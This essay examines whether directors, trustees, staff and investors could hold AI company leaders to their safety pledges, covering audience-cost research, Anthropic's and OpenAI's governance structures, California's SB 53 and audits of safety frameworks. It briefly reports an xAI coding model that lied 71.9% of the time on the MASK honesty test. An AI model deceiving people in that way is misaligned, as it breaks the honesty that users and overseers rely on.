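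People who say they dislike inconsistency may be judging a leader's competence instead. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes a study its author co-wrote with Nicholas Sambanis. It reports that audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader protects the country's reputation, and that earlier research therefore overestimated audience costs. If employees and directors think the same way, they will forgive a broken pledge more readily when the product then succeeds.

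Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the results of experiments by Tomz, Levendusky and Horowitz, Chaudoin, and Kertzer and Brutger as "somewhat mixed". People seem to punish inconsistency, but some punish it more than others, depending on who they are and what they think of the policy.

### Promises to hold back

Safety pledges usually promise restraint, so a company breaks one by doing what it said it would not do. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, tested this kind of broken promise. They reasoned that if the public values consistency, it should punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, as well as one who makes an empty threat. Respondents punished both, but they punished the president who made an empty threat more.

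*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and got a different result. Respondents again punished the empty threat, but a president who joined a war after promising to stay out had as much support as one who had been consistent. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke. It suggests that the effect may depend on the period or the context. Still, of the two experiments closest to a broken safety pledge, one found a smaller penalty than Tomz's 16 points and the other found none, so 16 points is probably too high an estimate of how people would react to a broken pledge.

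The comparison with war might overstate how strongly audiences would punish a broken safety pledge. A president who joins a war exposes his own citizens to casualties and higher taxes, which gives them a reason to be angry. A chief executive who releases a model early may make the staff richer, while most of the risk falls on people outside the company. But some employees joined their company because of its safety promises, and they may feel deceived in a way that a survey respondent reading about an imaginary president would not.

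### Excuses

In the experiments in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012), a president who said that new information had made backing down the right choice lost much less support than one who gave no such reason. According to Snyder and Borghard, an early version of the study, from 2009, found that whether people punished the president depended most on his control over what they learned early in a crisis. Audience costs "shrink dramatically" when he can shape how the public sees the crisis.

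Some excuses for breaking a commitment are good. Snyder and Borghard note that the Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending it MiG fighter aircraft. Carrying out the threat just to be consistent would have been foolish. A company that promised an expensive safeguard against a danger that turned out not to exist should also be able to drop it. If insiders forgave only excuses of this kind, a pledge would be more sensible and no less believable. This breaks down when they can't tell a real change in circumstances from an invented one.

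Staff at an AI company are better placed than voters to check a leader's excuse for breaking a promise. Citizens cannot check a president's claims about secret intelligence, but when a chief executive says that new tests show a model is safe, the staff listening may have run those tests. They may know little, however, about a rival's unreleased model or a private conversation with a government official, and excuses based on competition rely on that sort of information. Directors may be worse off than staff because they are few, work part-time and learn much of what they know about the company from its managers. They have the power to reject an excuse, but they may need employees to tell them it is false.

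### What historians found in real crises

Snyder and Borghard doubted that survey results would hold in real politics, so they examined crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states. They coded all 54 crises involving the United States for the clarity of the threat, and reviewed those of other democracies less formally. They then studied the cases that looked most favourable to the theory of audience costs. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action before its leader threatened it and then punished the leader for not following through, which would have been the most persuasive evidence for the theory.

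One reason is that leaders seldom make threats they can't back out of. An earlier study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing examined crises across the twentieth century and found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without specifying them. If the other side defied them, they could say that its action was not the kind they had warned about, that some token gesture had fulfilled the threat, or that they would respond later.

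A company can avoid a safety pledge in similar ways. It can say that a new model is only an update, which the pledge doesn't cover, that a shorter set of tests was enough, or that the full safety report will come after the release. Some safety frameworks are much more precise than a warning of grave consequences, but the precision helps only if someone other than the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

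The clearest ultimatum that Snyder and Borghard found came during the Suez crisis of 1956, after Egypt nationalised the canal. Britain and France demanded that Egyptian and Israeli forces withdraw from the canal area within 12 hours and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions there. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, then accepted a ceasefire on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit.

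If voters punish empty threats, this should have badly damaged the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, politically. But in September, 49% of the British public disapproved of giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% approved. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. He resigned in January 1957, for what Snyder and Borghard call compelling health reasons, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. His critics mostly attacked him for putting Britain in an impossible position and for lying to Parliament about the secret plan with Israel. A minority in his own party did want him to keep fighting, but they had wanted a hard line from the beginning.

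Suez is an imperfect test because Britain did use some force, and voters could see that an ally had made it stop, which many people would accept as an excuse. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and that under the theory, a token use of force should increase a leader's exposure to punishment. They seem right, but voters still had the excuse, so the lack of punishment may be due as much to American pressure as to indifference about the broken threat.

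Voters appeared to punish President Jimmy Carter over the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that they did so for his weakness and incompetence rather than for the gap between his words and his actions. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Carter's approval rose from 32% just before the seizure to 61% in early December. By January, 58% of Americans said he should have taken stronger action. Public opinion had already turned against him when he threatened military action in April 1980. He then attempted a rescue that failed, and he lost the election that November.

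Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial part in any of them.

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, made the main reply to this kind of historical evidence. If audience costs work, leaders avoid making threats they might have to abandon, and other countries yield to the threats leaders do make. Audiences then have few broken threats to punish. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens but think Schultz overstates it, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out a threat, and historians can see what happens to those leaders next. Statistical studies have not settled the dispute. Snyder and Borghard cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, who found that the standard databases consist largely of cases in which no leader made a relevant threat.

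Both sides have a point, but the use of vague threats supports Schultz a little more than the critics allow, because leaders would have less reason to hedge if nobody ever held them to what they said. By the same reasoning, the escape clauses in AI companies' frameworks suggest that the people who drafted them expected trouble from somebody if the company broke an unconditional promise. They may have expected it from courts or regulators rather than staff.

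In one respect, the historical studies apply less well to safety pledges than the experiments do. Snyder and Borghard studied only threats made during a crisis and left out promises and commitments that leaders had made well in advance. Safety frameworks are also commitments made well in advance.

Their account of how Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, judged the ultimatum is more useful to outsiders trying to assess a company. Film of a huge antiwar rally in London's Trafalgar Square led him to cancel his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He looked at whether voters supported the policy, and there is no evidence that he asked whether they would punish Eden for backing down. Governments could assess an AI company in the same way, by asking whether its directors and senior researchers agree with a pledge as well as whether they could punish the chief executive for breaking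 it.

### Companies that missed their climate targets

Corporate climate targets are a closer comparison, because they are also voluntary, public and due years after the announcement. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 firms with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 9% of the firms missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on theirs without saying whether they had met them.

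Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant change in share prices, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after firms missed their targets. The press hardly reported the failures. Yet when the same firms announced the targets, press coverage had become more favourable and their environmental ratings had improved.

The result is a serious warning about AI companies' pledges, particularly those that a company could quietly stop mentioning. It is weaker evidence that investors don't care about broken promises, because most of them may not have known about missed targets that neither the company nor the newspapers mentioned. AI companies get far more scrutiny than the average firm with an emissions target, and journalists and researchers compare successive versions of their safety frameworks. Jiang, Kim and Lu measured only the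 reactions of outsiders and shareholders, so they could have missed anger among a firm's own engineers.

Research on employees mostly concerns promises their firm made to them, about things like pay, training or promotion. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao and colleagues, 2007) combined the results of 51 studies. Employees who thought their employer had broken its promises trusted it less, were less satisfied with their jobs, performed worse and were more likely to say they intended to leave. But the analysis found no significant link between this belief and whether they actually left.

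Those studies are largely correlational, and unhappy employees may be quicker to conclude that their employer has broken a promise. A safety pledge also benefits the public more than the staff, so its breach would probably feel less personal to many employees than a cancelled promotion. AI researchers may be readier than most people to act on their anger because rival companies want to hire them. Even so, a survey in which they said they would resign over a broken pledge would be poor evidence that they would do it.

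## What charters, share classes and laws let each group do

Charters and laws set out what directors and researchers are entitled to do if a leader breaks a pledge, but nobody can know in advance whether they would punish that leader. A company's charter determines who elects its directors. State law determines who can sue those directors, and which employees a company may not punish for reporting a danger. These documents can prove that a group has no formal power over the chief executive. They are much weaker evidence that a group with power would use it, since trustees could hold the right to remove directors for twenty years without ever removing one.

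### Anthropic's five classes of shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It filed an amended version on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Anthropic's five classes of stock.

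| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, called Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors, and generally nothing else |
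| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters |

Classes E, F and T carry votes but no claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that general matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome on these matters "regardless of how they vote."

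The seven founders direct the Class F vote by majority, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Two of the seven are siblings: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. If they agree, they need only two more founders to side with them. They may find that support easily, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the group left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed united since.

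The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, which would give all seven about 61% if they voted together. If they deadlock, which could happen if one left or abstained, the Class F share votes in proportion to everyone else's shares.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes that tie-breaking rule in its comparison of the prospectus's seven drafts. The first draft had no founder share, and Anthropic added it in a later one. The addition left the trust with its majority of the board but took control of general matters away from the other shareholders. It would also protect the founders from investors, whether those investors wanted to replace directors for being too cautious or punish the founders for being reckless.

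### How the trust could remove a chief executive

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. A company spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the 2026 prospectus contains the same limit.

The trustees would have to work through the board to replace Amodei as chief executive. If all four directors elected by the trust wanted to replace him, they could outvote the other three. If one of the four sided with him, the trustees could remove that director, appoint someone else and wait for the board to vote again. This would be slower than dismissing him directly and would give him time to rally support, but a determined group of trustees could do it. The trustees had much less power in 2023, when they chose only one of the five directors.

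Anthropic says its trustees are independent of its management and investors and have no share in its profits. Unlike employees with shares, they would therefore make no money if the company backed away from a safety commitment to increase profits.

The trustees might still not care much about a particular pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the prospectus closely, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees would probably act against a chief executive who had lied to the board, but they might well accept a carefully argued decision to drop a safety test.

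The four directors also don't have to do what the trustees who appointed them want. They have responsibilities to shareholders as well, and they may see the retreat differently. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 could happen at Anthropic.

A safety and risk committee handles some of the safety work of Anthropic's board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job but exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. The trust's power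 therefore allows her to help pick candidates for the board, although the trustees still decide who fills their four seats.

### Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trustees have less formal say over the wording of Anthropic's safety pledges than over who sits on the board. The board must consult them about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but they cannot veto a change.

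Being consulted does give the trustees advance warning, which they could use to replace directors who supported the change. Replacing directors over one disputed paragraph would be drastic, and trustees who did it often would soon struggle to recruit new ones. The threat is more credible if the company retreats so far from its commitments that the trustees have lost confidence in the directors anyway.

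Their right to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports is more practical, because a chief executive who wanted a lenient reviewer would need their agreement. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a weak safety case from them, though it does not let them stop a release.

### When the founders and staff disagree with the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. Voting to overrule the trust is probably an important use of the Class E shares, whose holders can vote on little else.

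Employees can therefore influence a fight between the founders and the trustees, although they can't use their Class E shares to start action against a leader who has broken a pledge. If the trustees changed the board to dismiss that leader, the founders would need the employees' support to reverse the change. With that support, the leader might escape punishment.

Many Anthropic employees would have money at stake. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and their remaining shares now have a public price too. If a dispute over the chief executive made the share price fall sharply, employees would see within minutes how much supporting the trust was costing them.

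Before the prospectus appeared, critics worried more about investors overruling the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not disclosed the required majorities, and the post suggested that Amazon and Google might hold a large fraction of the shares. The new share classes make such an override much less likely, at least in ordinary votes. Strategic partners with Class N shares can't vote in these, and all the Class A holders together can cast at most 49.9% of the votes, so outside investors would now need the founders' support.

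The structure has not yet faced a serious conflict between the founders and the trustees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and the trustees' directors tried to intervene.

The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it lapses once enough of them leave. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. International Business Times Australia puts the whole process at about eighteen months, while the Los Angeles Times puts it at about three years.

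The founders and employees would lose their special votes at the same time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for shareholders to force out directors who had delayed a profitable product. But the trust would gain this stronger position only after at least five of the seven founders had gone, which could take decades.

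### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation owned only about a quarter of the corporation, but it had the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and could also remove them.

OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets. It had begun as a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating from California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions for not objecting. California's, Rob Bonta, reached a parallel agreement that included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

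Under the Delaware conditions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance the two. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. A director who objected to weakening the structure could therefore warn colleagues that they would have to explain the change to the attorney general.

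The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power. It can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. If a chief executive loosened the Preparedness Framework, the committee could still stop a model that met the new rules. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a single release, and its trustees would have to work through the directors.

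OpenAI's two boards overlapped almost completely at the start, which is a serious weakness in its structure. Every director of the corporation, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation's right to remove the corporation's directors largely meant that those directors could remove one another. The one foundation director outside this overlap was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He sits only on the foundation's board but may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer, with access to the information its directors regularly receive.

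Jennings required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the corporation's board. Two such directors can ask awkward questions and alert others, but they can't outvote the rest of the foundation's board.

### Alphabet and Meta

Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a public benefit corporation or has a trust or foundation above its board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each and together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's votes through a similar class of shares.

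Both companies concentrate votes in a few hands, but their chief executives are in very different positions. Page and Brin could remove Sundar Pichai as Alphabet's chief executive if they agreed to, and two people can coordinate much more easily than a whole board or workforce. But Alphabet's share structure doesn't show whether either of them would mind if Google broke a safety pledge.

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, so he can replace directors who try to dismiss him. Other insiders can argue with him, leave or sell their shares, but they can't vote him out. The Legal 500 reports that in 2026 a lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery challenged a reorganisation of Meta's shares intended to preserve his control. The Straits Times similarly contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose share offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has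 to persuade some of his co-founders.

### Who can sue over a public benefit purpose

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do so. A non-shareholder who feared harm from an unsafe model could not bring such a case, even if the company says it acts for humanity's benefit.

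The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold. At the offering price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion. After the listing, a group needed only about 24,000 shares, and employees who owned Class A shares could join it.

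OpenAI had not yet listed its shares when Anthropic did (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026), so an OpenAI shareholder would still have needed the full 2%, alone or with others.

Qualifying to bring such a case is much easier than winning it. Directors generally meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who weakened a pledge could argue that keeping up with less careful rivals served that purpose, and a judge would probably be reluctant to overrule them.

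The prospect of a lawsuit might still affect how directors behave. They would have a reason to record why they dropped a safeguard and what advice they received, and a director who disagreed could insist on putting the objection in the minutes. But careful records would also make it easier for the board to defend dropping the safeguard.

### What the law protects when staff report a danger

California's SB 53 protects some employees at frontier AI companies who report a danger. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, for giving information to

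- the state attorney general or a federal authority,
- a person with authority over them, or
- another employee in a protected role who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law uses that term only for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

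Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These rules cover a safety tester who takes evidence of a dangerous model to the attorney general, but not a tester who takes it to a newspaper or a sales engineer who hears about it. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its board, but they don't clearly fit any category of recipient because they don't employ or supervise the company's researchers. A tester who wanted to warn them might be safer reporting to a director or to the state.

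Breaking a pledge also doesn't necessarily violate SB 53, because, as Gallagher observed, Anthropic keeps its detailed promises in the voluntary RSP. An employee who reported that Anthropic had skipped a test required only by the RSP might have to show that this created a catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do if the company had never measured the risk.

The employee would have a better case if the company had lied. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that broke a voluntary promise to run a safety test could also break the law by claiming it had run the test.

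### An open retreat

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive openly proposes amending the RSP to drop a promise to complete a set of biological weapons tests before each release.

The directors and trustees would learn of the plan first. Most employees and the public would learn of it when Anthropic published the new version, unless somebody told them sooner. Four directors could block it, but the trustees could do so only by persuading or replacing directors. Employees and public shareholders would have no vote on the policy, although a large enough group of shareholders could sue.

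OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could respond to a similar change by halting the next release until the company had run the tests. Meta's directors could vote against Zuckerberg, but he could replace them.

Anthropic's directors could also dismiss Amodei, but would have little reason to after approving his proposal. The trustees would have to replace enough directors to form a new majority, and the founders could then ask employees to help overrule the trust.

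Similar powers have had very different results. A Fortune (2026) article on independent boards that guard a company's mission compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The legal scholar Jesse Fried criticised the Ben & Jerry's board because its members could do great damage to the parent company, Unilever, and were hard to remove. During a dispute involving Ben & Jerry's, several American states divested almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings.

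OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board also had the power to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but it reversed its decision after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. The ice cream company's guardians proved harder to dislodge, which a reader could not have predicted from the charters alone.

### A quiet retreat

Now suppose that the RSP stays the same, but executives cut the tests short to meet a deadline and release the model.

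At first, only the testers and their managers might know that a test is missing. Employees who can read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports may not notice if the rest of the report looks thorough. The outside reviewers are more likely to notice if they compare the report with the policy and have access to the underlying records.

A tester who knew about the breach before the release could report it through Anthropic's anonymous channel, but had no authority to stop the release. The board had that authority, but it gets only quarterly accounts of such reports, so the model might have been on sale for nearly three months before the directors heard about the breach. OpenAI's safety committee would face the same difficulty if managers concealed the missing tests from the directors, because Kolter's right to see what the directors see would not reveal the concealment.

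Once the directors found out, Amodei's job could be in more danger than if he had openly retreated from the commitment. They would not have approved the decision, and if he had known about the missing tests, they could accuse him of deceiving them. Even trustees who cared little about biological testing might object to deception.

In the formula for the expected audience cost, these differences could balance out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders are certain to notice an open retreat but have only a 0.2 chance of objecting to it and then a 0.3 chance of acting together. The chance of punishment is 1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If insiders have only a 0.2 chance of noticing a quiet retreat, but then a 0.8 chance of objecting and a 0.5 chance of acting together, the chance of punishment is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

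If a faster reporting channel doubled the chance of noticing a quiet retreat to 0.4, the chance of punishment would also double, to 0.16. The chance of punishment for the open retreat would not change, because everyone had already noticed it. A leader who expected the channel to work would have a reason to bring the proposal to the board instead of hiding it.

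## Audits of whether companies keep their pledges

Nobody can punish a company for retreating from a pledge unless they recognise the retreat. Several groups of researchers have tried to make this easier by checking what AI companies do, or what their safety policies contain. Most had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, using only documents the companies released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the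 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the eight that did still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.

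A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and too much detail could help a thief. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

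A high score does not show that directors, employees or investors made a company comply. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose whether the commitments changed anything they did, which is unclear from the public record.

A low score also doesn't show that insiders tried to enforce a pledge and failed. They may not have known about the lapse or minded it, or the company may have done what it pledged without publishing any evidence. The scores don't record whether anyone inside the company resisted a leader who wanted to drop a pledge.

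One indicator does concern insiders, because it covers whether companies empower their trust and safety teams, for example by letting them block malicious users. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, had published evidence that they did. OpenAI did not earn this point but still had the highest score of any company.

### Grades for the frameworks themselves

The latest comparable scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts assigned letter grades in the fields they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Four of the nine companies had signed the White House commitments.

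| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind in 2026) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C− | D+ |

Of the other five, xAI got a D for its framework. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. None of the last four had published a framework.

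The experts graded each framework on its quality, not on whether the company followed it, so a company could fully comply with a weak framework and still get a D. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks in more detail, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

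Both scorecards found that it was often unclear who inside a company was responsible for checking compliance or had the authority to act on a breach. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's experts noted that OpenAI's leadership could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An employee who thinks a model breaches the framework may therefore be able to complain only to the people who want to release the model.

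The institute's experts also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with that finding. Such publicity can come late, though. The index appeared about five months after Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026.

### Why compliance is hard to judge

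An outside reviewer with access to a company's records and staff could answer questions that public documents leave open. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews. Even with good access, a reviewer might struggle to decide whether the company had kept its pledges.

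Vague wording is a large part of why pledges are hard to audit. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which the company must consult an expert, which would let a reviewer check whether it did.

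OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute over the wording of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity, and critics said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act independently for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

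Precise wording helps, but it doesn't settle every dispute. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the rule included a number, anyone who compared the two documents could see the conflict, whereas OpenAI's critics had to argue about what a sentence meant.

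Reviewers can also get the answer wrong. They may clear a company that has broken its framework, especially if they want to keep it as a client or sell it other services. They may also accuse a company that has complied. Homewood and colleagues mainly worry that such a false alarm would bring undeserved bad publicity, but it would also weaken the leader's reason to keep the pledge.

Suppose a leader loses 20 on average if a reviewer reports a breach, after allowing for the chance that insiders ignore the report. Keeping the pledge costs 10, and the reviewer catches 80% of real breaches. These numbers are invented. If the reviewer wrongly accuses 10% of leaders who comply, keeping the pledge costs 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 and breaking it costs 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the leader keeps it. If the reviewer wrongly accuses 40% of them, keeping the pledge costs 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. Breaking it still costs 16,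 so the leader breaks it. In general, the leader keeps the pledge when

(d − f) × c > k

where d is the chance that the reviewer catches a real breach, f is the chance of a false alarm, c is the expected loss from an adverse report and k is again the cost of keeping the pledge. A reviewer who accuses everybody catches every breach and deters nobody. False alarms should do less damage among the staff who ran the tests, because they can see that the reviewer is wrong.

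Homewood and colleagues write that staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, are bound by confidentiality agreements, or want to protect their high pay. They cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when all their members stood to gain, and suggest that a release that raises the company's value could have the same effect. Staff may also worry about legal liability, because a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

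Employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have kept from senior managers. Private interviews and anonymous surveys make that more likely. Formal protection may not be enough, since the Future of Life Institute's experts found that the records of several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did not match their whistleblowing policies.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including both the capabilities that put a model at ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to detect when a model was approaching that level. Defining ASL-4 early would have prevented the company from fitting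 the rules to a model it already wanted to sell.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised the policy so that ASLs referred to sets of safeguards, and the new version no longer included the promise. In May 2025, after tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic released it as its first model with ASL-3 protections. The policy at the time did not include the warning sign evaluations for ASL-4. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, reported this on the day of the release, about seven months after the revision.

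An Anthropic spokesperson told the journalist that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October revision and the old versions on the company's website. The main page listing those versions didn't mention that the promise was gone, but a marked-up PDF linked from it discussed the change. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That answered half of the complaint, since the 2023 promise had also covered the warning sign evaluations.

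The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy at will, citing the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete replied that the trust itself appeared to be behind schedule. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

Whether Anthropic broke this promise depends partly on which version of the policy a reviewer uses. The May 2025 text no longer contained the promise, so a reviewer using it would have found no breach. Under the 2023 text, a reviewer would probably have found one, although a commenter on the article suggested that Anthropic might not yet have "reached" ASL-3, because it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution without concluding that the model needed them.

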